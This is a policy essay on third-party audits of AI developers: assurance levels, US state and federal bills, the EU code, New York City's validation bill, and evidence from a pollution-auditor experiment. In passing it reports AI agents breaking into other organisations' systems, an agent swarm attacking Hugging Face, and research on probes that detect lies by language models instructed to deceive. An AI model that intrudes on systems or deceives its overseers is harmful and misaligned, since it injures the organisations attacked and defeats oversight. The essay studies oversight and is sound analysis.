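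Suppose a developer says it monitors every AI agent that works inside the company. At level 1, the auditor might test the monitoring software but would largely have to trust the company's list of agents. At level 2, the auditor could compare that list with additional non-public evidence, such as records of computing use and interviews with staff. At level 3, the auditor would rely even less on the company's word, perhaps by collecting the computing records directly. At level 4, the auditor would need enough evidence to rule out serious deception, such as running agents in a data centre the company had never mentioned.

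Brundage and colleagues consider level 1 the best of current practice and recommend it for frontier AI in general. They want the leading companies to reach level 2 soon. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, so they ask governments, philanthropists and companies to pay for research and trials. METR's recent assessment at Anthropic had some features of level 2 but covered much less than a level 2 audit would.

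Under the proposal, governments could encourage audits without relying on a single law that makes them compulsory. They could require an audit before buying a model for health care or defence, and require their suppliers to insure against AI risks, which would give insurers a reason to want audits too. A nonprofit body would oversee the auditors under government-approved standards and could withdraw a bad auditor's accreditation. It would resemble the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit US listed companies. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties, and standard contract terms would make it harder for a company to seek out a lenient auditor.

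Many of the proposal's co-authors work in the field it would expand. They include staff of Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, as well as UL Solutions, which tests and certifies products, and the AI Underwriting Company, which has a certification scheme for AI agents. They know the practical problems well, but their employers could gain work or influence if audits became standard.

### State laws and bills

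Illinois is the first state to require yearly outside audits of frontier models, according to the consulting firm ML Strategies. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, also requires developers to publish and annually update a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The law sets rules for the auditor's access and for how developers keep and publish the results, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The Coalition campaigns for such laws and contributed to the wording of this one.

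A summer 2025 draft of California's frontier AI law, SB 53, would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030. Legislators removed that requirement before they passed the bill in September. The final law requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model's catastrophic risks, but a developer that used none appears to comply by saying so.

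In 2026 California added two laws about AI auditors. SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups on standards for independent verification organisations, the usual American name for outside bodies that would check developers. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. California still doesn't require frontier developers to hire an auditor.

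Virginia is at an earlier stage. Its HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study how the state might license auditors, and the Transparency Coalition expects a licensing bill in early 2027.

New York followed a similar course to California. Early drafts of the state's RAISE Act required a yearly independent audit, but the version the legislature passed in June 2025 did not. Governor Hochul signed the act that December. A follow-up law, signed on March 27, 2026, requires developers to be more transparent and establishes an office to oversee them, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026).

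#### The New York bill in detail

A bill in Albany would bring the audits back. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), a large frontier developer would have to hire a "third party verifier" every year. The verifier would report on four matters:

- whether the developer had followed its own published safety framework
- where the framework needed more clarity or detail before anyone could check compliance
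- whether the developer had followed the rules on redacting its public documents
- whether the developer's statements about catastrophic risk conflicted with the verifier's findings

The fourth is especially useful because, if a company tells the public it has tested a model thoroughly, someone who has seen the tests would have to say whether that is true.

The bill's main weakness is that the developer writes the framework. A company that promises to "assess" each new model for its ability to help with cyberattacks could keep that promise with a few hours of work. The verifier could object that the promise was vague, but the bill doesn't require the verifier to judge whether the framework is strong enough for the risk. The EU's audits of large platforms have a similar weakness, since auditors start from the platform's own benchmarks.

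The verifier would see everything the developer had submitted to the state, the unredacted versions of its public documents, and any other material it reasonably needed. Its fee could not depend on the result. Until 2029 the developer could choose any verifier, provided that neither had a financial stake in the other. The state would have to write rules for accrediting verifiers by July 2028, and from January 2029 only accredited verifiers could do the work.

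The verifier would publish a summary within 60 days of finishing, leaving out trade secrets and security-sensitive details. The state's oversight office and attorney general could inspect the full report, but the bill would exempt it from the state's freedom of information law. A developer that failed to hire a verifier or provide access could face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The same penalties already apply to a developer that breaks its own framework, so a critical report could give the attorney general evidence for a case.

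The bill has made little progress. FastDemocracy's *S 10373* (2026) lists its last action as a referral to a Senate committee on May 15. The matching bill, the New York State Assembly's *Assembly Bill 11636* (2026), went to committee on July 29. Unless legislators act before the session closes at the end of the year, the sponsors will have to introduce both again.

### Washington's voluntary accord and unfinished bills

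The federal government has so far relied on voluntary measures. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that lets federal agencies examine the national security risks of the most advanced models for up to a month before release. Developers can decline to take part (Newsday, 2026).

On September 29, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

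1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

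Only the third layer is an independent review, and it is narrow because the auditor assesses the controls the company has chosen. If a company never thought to monitor for a certain danger, its controls could all work perfectly without detecting it.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories agreed, however, to meet regularly to develop standards, and the accord allows that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law.

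Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who may do the assessment, what makes them independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with reviews of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls it reviews. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their commercial relationships before work starts, and outside checks on their quality.

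Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so rules that favoured accredited firms would probably bring it business. But the differences between METR's terms at Anthropic and Transluce's at OpenAI show that the criticism is correct.

#### Bills in Congress

The U.S. House of Representatives' discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) has a part on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection. It also covers the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests frontier models. The June 2 draft still had blanks for the committee's name. In the Senate, Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, were backing a safety bill by late September, according to Gioino (2026), in *New York City writes bill to rein in AI*. Neither proposal had become law by early December. Bills not enacted before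 the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

The federal government has also tried to stop states from regulating AI. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a larger bill, but Trump then set up a task force in the Justice Department to sue states over such laws. Its first target, Colorado, greatly weakened its own law five weeks after the suit, as Gioino recounts. A state that requires audits must therefore consider whether it would defend the requirement in court.

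### The EU's code of practice

European law comes closer to expecting outside evaluation of frontier models, though with exceptions. The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has a safety and security chapter for the models that could cause the most widespread harm. Developers who sign it agree to have qualified independent evaluators test these models, in addition to running their own tests.

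A signatory can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process. It can also skip it if it looked for qualified evaluators early enough and could not appoint any, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is realistic, given how few organisations can do this work, but it gives signatories a reason not to search hard. The signatory gives the evaluators' reports to the EU's AI Office, or explains why there are none, though the public may see much less.

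Outside review under the code mainly evaluates a particular model, unlike a yearly audit of a company's promises. An outside team could test the model well and still learn little about the company's internal use of AI, which Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine.

### New York City's Intro 2602

In September 2026 Julie Menin, the speaker of the New York City Council, proposed Intro 2602, which would make it illegal to market, sell or deploy an AI model in the city without third-party validation. The rule would apply to far more than frontier models. *Should AI Be Regulated City by City?* (2026), an opinion article in AlleyWatch, a publication for the city's start-ups, describes the main terms.

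Validators would assess data quality, bias, the model's decisions, privacy, security and anything else the city's Cyber Command required. Every system would need a "kill switch". The business and the validator would each face a penalty of $25,000 per instance. Menin has said that the penalty would apply separately to each agent in a swarm. A business could therefore owe $17.5 million in penalties for a swarm of about 700 agents, the size of the one that attacked Hugging Face.

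The topics suit some models better than others. A validator could examine a hiring tool's data and decisions in the usual way, covering much more than the impact ratios required by Local Law 144, New York City's existing audit rule. With a general-purpose chatbot, the validator would have to choose which of its thousands of uses to test. The list also omits purpose, although a validator can't judge whether data is suitable without knowing what the model is for.

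#### The case for the bill

Menin argues that New York regulates barber shops and nail salons while AI has very little regulation, and that people will trust AI more if someone has checked it. Menin, a former commissioner of the department that now enforces Local Law 144, believes cities should act when the federal government doesn't. Chen (2026) notes in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* that the bill followed several incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, including those of federal agencies.

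A small clinic that buys transcription software can't inspect the model behind it, and a hundred clinics would waste effort if each tried. One competent outside validation before sale could serve them all. Making the validator liable would discourage careless approvals, which Local Law 144 does little to prevent.

#### Scope

The bill's most serious problem is its breadth. AlleyWatch asks whether a Brooklyn accounting firm that uses an AI assistant would be "deploying" a model and therefore need to have it validated. If so, thousands of businesses would have to vouch for software they can't examine. If not, the council should state that in the bill. The council could fix the breadth problem by putting the duty on the company that supplies the model, and on a customer only if it changes the model or uses it for something the validator didn't consider.

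The US Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, makes a related objection in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals* (Tomkowitz, 2026), testimony published on October 26. The Chamber argues that the package's definitions could cover routine, low-risk software, and that validation before sale could work as a system of official approval. It would limit the duty to clearly defined high-risk uses and replace compulsory approval with "a risk-based assessment and documentation framework".

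Limiting the rule to high-risk uses would be an improvement, but the Chamber doesn't say who would carry out its alternative assessment. If the developer could do it, the city would lose the independent check that was the reason for the bill.

An AI model is also harder to tie to a city than a barber shop is, because a developer may train it in one state and run it in another. Developers may update their models continuously. If every update counted as a new model, a developer that released one each week would need 52 validations a year, but if no update counted, the certificate would soon describe a version no longer in use. AlleyWatch also expects that some small companies would stop selling to New Yorkers, while Google and Meta could afford the extra lawyers.

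#### Standards and validators

The Chamber wants clear public standards before enforcement begins. This is reasonable, because without standards two validators could reach opposite conclusions about the same model and both be following the law. The EU recently postponed its rules for high-risk systems partly because the standards were late.

AlleyWatch also asks who would qualify as a validator and who would certify them. The question is harder because validators would share the penalties. A careful firm might refuse to approve a frontier model if it doesn't know what the city will later count as a fault, and the work could then go to firms that understand the risk less well. S. 10373 is better on this point because the state would write its accreditation rules before requiring developers to use accredited verifiers.

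The table compares four of the proposals.

| | Brundage and colleagues | S. 10373 | White House accord | Intro 2602 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who undergoes review** | Frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Companies that train and deploy frontier models | Anyone who markets, sells or deploys an AI model in the city |
| **When** | At intervals and after major changes, with continuous monitoring | Every year | During training and deployment | Before sale or use |
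| **Compared with what** | The company's claims and policies, the law and best practice | The company's safety framework and public statements | The company's own controls | A list of topics, which the city can extend |
| **By whom** | Independent experts, in time with accreditation | A verifier the company chooses, accredited from 2029 | An external auditor or evaluator | A third-party validator |
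| **After a failure** | The board gets the full report and recommendations | The state can seek up to $1 million, then $3 million | The company is expected to fix the problem | $25,000 per instance |

#### OpenAI's position

OpenAI has supported some kinds of outside review and opposed others. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate in 2023 to regulate AI and suggested independent audits. In 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be a disaster, as Gioino reports. OpenAI has since signed the White House accord and invited in four assessors.

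These positions are compatible, because an audit can report on a company without stopping a launch. Intro 2602 falls between the two categories. A private validator would make the judgement, but a developer couldn't sell its product in the city without a validation, so for the developer, failing to get one would be much like being refused approval.

The council invited the chief executives of five AI companies to its October 5 hearing. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta arranged to send other staff instead, and SpaceXAI was not expected to send anyone. Intro 2602 was still a proposal when the Chamber published its testimony three weeks later.

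### How a requirement could do harm

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, supports the aim of third-party assessment. Its *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns, however, that under a bad system assessors could miss the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or "do more to protect AI companies than people". It gives the example of Local Law 144, which seems to have been too narrow to change much of what employers do.

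A certificate can protect a company if courts or customers treat it as proof of care. As first drafted in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let a developer cite certification as a defence in some lawsuits over injury or damage, which would have given developers a strong reason to seek it. But if an auditor missed a fault in a model, someone harmed by that fault could have had a weaker claim against the developer.

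A second problem is that nobody yet knows how to measure some of what legislators want audited. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that it is hard to build tests that reliably measure what assessors intend, or to predict how people will use a general-purpose model. Although a law requiring a yearly test of "catastrophic risk" can't make the test accurate, it can require the auditor to explain how confident they are in the result, which is the purpose of the assurance levels.

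The Transparency Coalition is more optimistic, because accounting firms already audit large companies and depend on their reputations. It cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the accounts of Enron, the energy company that hid its debts. That example also supports the opposite view, since Andersen's great reputation didn't stop it from approving the accounts.

### A clearinghouse to assign auditors

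The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes a federal clearinghouse to prevent developers from picking lenient auditors. It would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards, collect fees from AI companies that joined the scheme, and assign an accredited firm to each audit. Auditors could then write harsh reports without worrying that the developer would hire a competitor next time.

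Garcia and Siegel Singh compare outside audits of AI with crash tests for cars, safety tests for toys and trials of new drugs, in which the manufacturer's word isn't enough. They write that claims about AI safety "still rely entirely" on developers or on vendors the developers select. That describes most current reviews fairly well, but "entirely" is slightly too strong, since government institutes test some frontier models and METR has tested Chinese ones without their developers' help.

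They chose a clearinghouse over a new regulator partly because they expect recent Supreme Court decisions to weaken the independence and expertise of federal agencies. Private auditors would do the technical work and the government would oversee them. The clearinghouse could still come under political pressure, for example over which firms to accredit.

The fee scheme's biggest limitation could be that it would be opt-in. A developer that expected a bad report could stay out and keep hiring its own assessors, so the clearinghouse might mostly audit the companies that needed it least. Congress could reduce this problem by requiring developers to join before selling frontier models to the federal government, much as Brundage and colleagues suggest for audits in general.

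## Who chooses and pays the reviewer, and what the reviewer may see

The case for a clearinghouse rests on the idea that auditors report more honestly when the company under review neither chooses nor pays them. No experiment seems to have tested this on AI auditors. The best evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes what happened when four economists changed how pollution auditors there were assigned and paid.

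### An experiment on pollution auditors

Since 1996 Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to hire a certified auditor, who visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution and reports to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors. They paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported, even though audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years running, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for false reports.

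The economists worked with the regulator and included all 473 plants that were subject to the rule around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, about half of the plants, chosen at random, came under a new arrangement:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
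3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

Near the end, the colleges also re-checked some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors.

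| | Old system | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings just under the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Re-checks just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported 93% of plants as within the limit for particulates, but 59% of the re-checks found levels above it. The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80% but did not end them, as the gap between 39% and 14% shows. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them, so the improvement did not come from bringing in more honest firms.

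Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary). A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of that figure, and capping their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the worst polluters. The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. Duflo and colleagues' explanation is that the regulator reserved its harshest penalties mostly for extreme violations, so accurate reports gave the worst polluters the most reason to cut pollution. The regulator ordered or threatened closure, or cut off a plant's utilities, in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

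The experiment can't show which of the four changes had the largest effect, because every plant in the new arrangement got all of them. The economists think they work best together, because plants would keep hiring lenient auditors without random assignment and could secretly pay assigned auditors without re-checks. Reported pollution jumped when the bonuses began, which is some separate evidence that they helped, but the researchers did not randomise that change.

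Gujarat's regulator began requiring random assignment in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The four economists belong to J-PAL, a research network.

### Which parts carry over to AI

The most useful lesson for AI is that Gujarat's safeguards did not prevent widespread false reporting while the plants chose and paid their auditors. Auditors had to be certified, could audit the same plant for only a limited number of consecutive years, and could lose their licences. All three measures are commonly proposed for AI auditors, and the EU already limits consecutive years for auditors of large platforms.

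Random assignment and central payment could work in much the same way for AI when there are many auditors and the task is routine, as with New York's hiring audits. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, but only a handful of organisations can assess a frontier model. A lottery among them would change little, and each newly assigned team would have to learn the developer's systems. For such complex work, the economists suggest assigning an auditor for longer than a year.

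Re-checks are harder to apply to frontier models. Two engineers who sample the same chimney with the same method should get similar results, and a second auditor could recalculate a hiring tool's impact ratios from the same records. But two competent assessors of a frontier model can disagree in good faith because one is better at drawing out its abilities. Bonuses for agreement would then reward assessors for doing what everyone else does. The re-checker also needs the same version of the model, which the developer may have replaced.

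Gujarat's audits met two other conditions that AI reviews often don't. The state decided what the auditors measured, whereas in AI the organization being reviewed often negotiates the scope, so even an auditor with guaranteed pay can end up honestly answering the wrong question. Gujarat also had legal limits and a regulator that enforced them. New York's hiring law sets no score that a tool must reach, so more honest audits there might change the published figures without changing any tools.

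The size of the effect probably doesn't transfer either. Many of the Gujarat auditors appear to have invented readings, and there is no comparable evidence about AI auditors, whose bias may be subtler. The economists believe the conflict of interest exists in every market where clients hire their auditors, but they warn that their findings may not hold in other sectors.

### Depending on a developer for more than money

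An evaluator who takes no fee can still depend on the developer. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) point out in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that the developer controls the terms whether it pays an evaluator or only grants one access. Several of these researchers belong to organisations that promote or carry out independent evaluation.

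Computing power can create the same dependence. Adan and colleagues studied documents on 12 African evaluation projects and found that evaluators who designed their own tests, but did not control the computers, data or funding for them, were at most partly independent. They count free credits from a technology company as only partial control, because the company can withdraw them. In a 2025 joint exercise by government institutes, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud and translated test data into Kiswahili. There is no record that they ran any of the models, so it is unclear whether they could have repeated the tests themselves.

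Ghanem and Al-Bander grade a reviewer's independence from 0 to 3 in three respects. The first is who controls and pays the reviewer. The second, for auditors who use AI to examine AI, is how much the two systems have in common, since models from the same family tend to miss the same things. The third is whether anyone could have altered the evidence. Logs that the developer controls get a 1. Records get a 2 if the developer has given an outside witness a digital fingerprint of them, so that later changes would be visible, and a 3 if secure hardware also prevents anyone from fabricating them.

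The overall grade is the lowest of the three. By this rule, the outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident gets at most a 1 because OpenAI controlled the records, however independent the investigators were. The rule is harsh on an audit with one weak point, so it helps to publish all three grades with the overall one.

Adding more AI reviewers does little if they make the same mistakes. If the correlation between their errors is *r*, *n* reviewers are equivalent to *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten reviewers are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and adding more never brings that number above two.

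### What tests from outside can show

A reviewer with black-box access can prove that a fault exists by producing an example. Showing that a fault is absent, or even rare, is much harder. Suppose a chatbot for benefit claimants gives dangerously wrong advice in a share *p* of conversations. The chance that *n* random test conversations contain no such failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table gives the chance of seeing at least one failure.

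| Test conversations | Fails 1 time in 100 | Fails 1 time in 1,000 | Fails 1 time in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 63% |
| 30,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 95% |

If a model has a probability *p* of failing each test, a reviewer needs about 3/*p* tests for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice in one of every 10,000 conversations would pass a test of 1,000 conversations about nine times out of ten. If 100,000 people each had one conversation with it a day, about ten of them would get dangerous advice. The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the tests resemble real conversations and that the reviewer recognises every failure.

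A reviewer with more information may need fewer tests. If a model fails in one of every 10,000 conversations, and the reviewer can see from the developer's logs that all the failures come from questions about disability payments, which make up 1% of conversations, the failure rate within that group is one in 100. The reviewer then needs only about 300 tests on that subject instead of 30,000 across all subjects.

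*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known argument for deeper access. A reviewer who sees only a chatbot's answers can't tell whether the model is safe or a separate filter is blocking its worst output. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct those answers and leave the underlying fault in place. White-box access to the model's internals lets the reviewer calculate which changes to an input would push the model towards failure, rather than guess. It also allows fine-tuning, which is brief extra training that can bring back harmful abilities the developer tried to remove.

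White-box access can also provide some evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose a reviewer suspects that a chatbot flatters users by agreeing with their politics. Testing the chatbot can only produce more examples of answers that look unbiased. But if the model's internal activity contains no trace of whether the user is liberal or conservative, the model can hardly be adjusting its answers to the user's politics. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the methods for reading such traces are still imperfect.

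Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access. They say it doesn't expose trade secrets, costs less, and lets an auditor keep using the same test when the developer rebuilds the model. It also lets the auditor measure what the system does, which leaves little room to dispute what the evidence means. They accept that it can't reveal a developer's intentions or whether the developer followed good practice.

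Cen and Alur also compare an audit to a legal case, in which someone must bear the burden of proof. A developer gains by granting little access if the law presumes that its model is acceptable until an auditor proves otherwise, but has a reason to grant more if the law requires it to show that the model is acceptable.

### How much access is enough?

Cen later tested the question with Goyal and colleagues, in the study that treats access as a scale. They used small neural networks called probes in place of human auditors, trained them on cases with known answers, and measured how well they did on new ones. They varied how deep into a model the probe had access, how many queries or transcripts it had, and the probe's size, which they used as a measure of computing power.

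The researchers used the probes to estimate a fairness gap, which is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. They also used them to detect a developer who submits the model's response to a different input in place of the real one, and to detect lies by four language models. They scored both detection tasks by AUC.

| | Fairness gap | Substituted responses | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
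| **Models audited** | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four large language models |
| **Effect of deeper access** | Error fell by 0.01–0.03 | AUC rose by about 0.19, from 0.50 | AUC rose by 0.13 with one inner layer; deeper layers added little |
| **Effect of more data** | Error fell by 0.04–0.10 with larger probes | Helped up to about 100 queries per model | AUC rose by 0.17 without inner layers, 0.06 with them |
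| **Effect of a larger probe** | Error fell by 0.02–0.10 | Rarely helped | AUC rose by at most 0.035 |

A fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so to measure it the auditor most needs a larger sample of outputs. To catch a substituted response, the auditor has to see inside the model, because the false answer looks plausible and a probe given only the final prediction did no better than guessing.

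For detecting lies, more data could partly make up for limited access to the model. A probe given 3,000 transcripts but no access to the inner layers had an AUC of 0.90, while one given 100 transcripts and a single inner layer had 0.92. A probe given both the larger sample and the inner layer reached 0.98. A developer that refuses to show an auditor its model's internals could therefore offer more data instead, though this wouldn't work for every kind of audit.

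The researchers trained the probes on models instructed to deceive, and the probes were much worse at detecting other kinds of lie. With the most data and full access, the average AUC was 0.99 on the kind used in training but 0.67 on others. On one kind, the probes for two of the models did no better than guessing. More data often worsened performance on the other kinds, perhaps because the probes learned details peculiar to their training cases. An auditor who reports that a lie detector is 99% reliable should therefore state which kinds of lie that figure covers.

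The study went no deeper than the model's inner layers, and its probes did not attack or fine-tune the models or examine training data. Two of the three jobs used small artificial classifiers. These limits mean the study doesn't refute Casper and colleagues, but it does show that a law requiring "full access" for every audit would sometimes give reviewers the wrong information. For checking a hiring tool's selection rates, records of 10,000 more applicants would probably be more useful than the source code.

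### Remedies and what they cost

When auditors are paid from a shared fund, their income no longer depends on satisfying the client. But someone has to set the fee, and if it is too low, auditors will skimp on the work, as they did in Gujarat. Someone also has to keep paying into the fund; the economists raised the money for theirs for the experiment. They tentatively estimate the reform's gross cost at about $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300. Brundage and colleagues want frontier AI to move away from direct payment before the industry grows much further, presumably because more firms will later depend on the existing arrangement.

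Disclosing interests takes little effort. AEF-1, an early standard for evaluators of frontier AI, requires evaluators to disclose theirs, including any financial dependence. Disclosure is particularly relevant because many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies that develop it, as Brundage and colleagues note. But it doesn't remove a conflict of interest, and leaves readers to judge how much the conflict matters.

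Cooling-off periods stop auditors from moving straight to a job with a company they have reviewed, so that they are less tempted to write a lenient report in the hope of an offer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that these periods limit people's careers and could make evaluators harder to recruit. Because so few people are qualified, the loss of expertise from a two-year ban might outweigh the gain in independence.

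Developers who fear leaks can have reviewers work in a secure room on their premises, where the reviewers can inspect the model but can't take it away. Nuclear inspections are a precedent, and the International Atomic Energy Agency employs over 300 inspectors to carry them out. But reviewers have to travel and work on machines that the developer controls. A remote connection is cheaper and lets reviewers run tests on the model's internals without copying them. They could develop the tests on a mock model first. Some test results could let a skilled person reconstruct parts of the model, so the developer and reviewer need a way to settle disputes over particular requests. Casper and colleagues argue that a developer's own staff may pose a greater risk of leaks than auditors, since competitors are always trying to hire those staff.

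Legal protection can cover invited evaluators for tests within the agreed scope, so they don't soften their findings for fear of a lawsuit. Negotiating this protection takes time, and a clause that makes evaluators notify the developer first can delay a warning. Uninvited researchers have no agreed scope and risk legal threats or loss of access, so they would need protection from a law or a public promise by the developer. Either would have to distinguish honest research from an attack that someone later calls research.

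### Accreditation and the British plan

Accreditation helps clients who can't judge an auditor's competence themselves, but it takes money and time and may shut out small firms. The auditors in Gujarat were all certified, and false reporting still occurred, so accreditation can't replace paying auditors independently or re-checking their work.

The British government hopes to build a profession of AI auditors, and its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) set out a plan in the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). DSIT counted 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market, which includes audits, testing and similar services. It valued the market at £1.01 billion in 2024 and thought it could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035. Third-party firms make up a fairly small part of the market. One obstacle, according to the law firm Burges Salmon, is that companies without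 clear guidance may withhold information from their assessors.

Progress on the plan's four immediate actions has been slow. techUK's *One year on* (2026) describes where the plan stood in September 2026. techUK is the trade association that leads the plan's industry advisory group.

| Promised in 2025 | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| A consortium to build a profession | Set up, and working on a voluntary code of ethics |
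| A framework of skills | In progress |
| A map of the information assessors need | In progress |
| A fund for new methods of assurance | Not yet open for applications, it seems; a Centre for AI Measurement has been launched to support its aims |

The UK's AI assurance fund is worth £11 million, according to the OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026). Applications were due to open in spring 2026, according to ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models*. The government has also launched a consortium led by BCS, the professional body for IT, with an initial term of only one year, according to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*. There was still no agreed set of skills for AI auditors and no professional body to enforce standards.

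UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, is developing accreditation for firms that certify organisations under ISO/IEC 42001. That standard covers how an organisation manages AI, so a certificate doesn't show that any particular model works.

None of the four actions changes who hires or pays the auditor. A larger market could make matters worse if firms compete mainly on price, as they did in Gujarat. The work on access to information looks more promising, because an auditor with the right to see certain records doesn't have to bargain for them.

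### Can a narrow review do harm?

One worry about limited reviews is that people will read a narrow finding as general approval. The usual reply is that a limited review, if published, is still better than none. An invented example shows how it could be better or worse. Of 100 models on sale, 20 have a serious fault. A narrow review catches six of these, and buyers who run their own checks catch half of the faulty models that reach them.

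| | Faulty models still in use |
|---|---|
| Buyers' checks only | 10 |
| Narrow review, then buyers' checks | 7 |
| Narrow review only, because buyers stop checking | 14 |

The review helps if buyers keep doing their own checks, but it does harm if they rely on it instead. A model that passes still has a 15% chance of being faulty (14 of 94), down from 20% before the review. A buyer who knew that would probably keep checking, but certificates rarely include such a figure.

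The defenders of limited reviews are therefore right when the report states plainly what the reviewer examined and what was left out. Kalkar and colleagues would limit each finding to a particular version, purpose, group of users and setting, and list everything excluded. The defenders are also right when the review finds a fault, because the fault exists whatever else went unexamined. The journalists who studied Amsterdam's welfare model never saw an applicant's file, yet they found a bias against parents that the city had missed.

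The critics are right when a narrow review finds nothing and someone uses that result to make a broader claim, avoid a better review or defend against a lawsuit. Making the reviewer more independent doesn't solve this problem. Ghanem and Al-Bander write that when an audit is badly designed, a high grade for independence only adds credibility to irrelevant findings.

The danger also depends on who reads the report. Gujarat's regulator already believed the old pollution audits were unreliable and mostly filed them as a formality, so the audits wasted money but probably misled few officials. A job applicant or hospital patient who hears that a model "passed its audit" is much less likely to know what the auditor left out.
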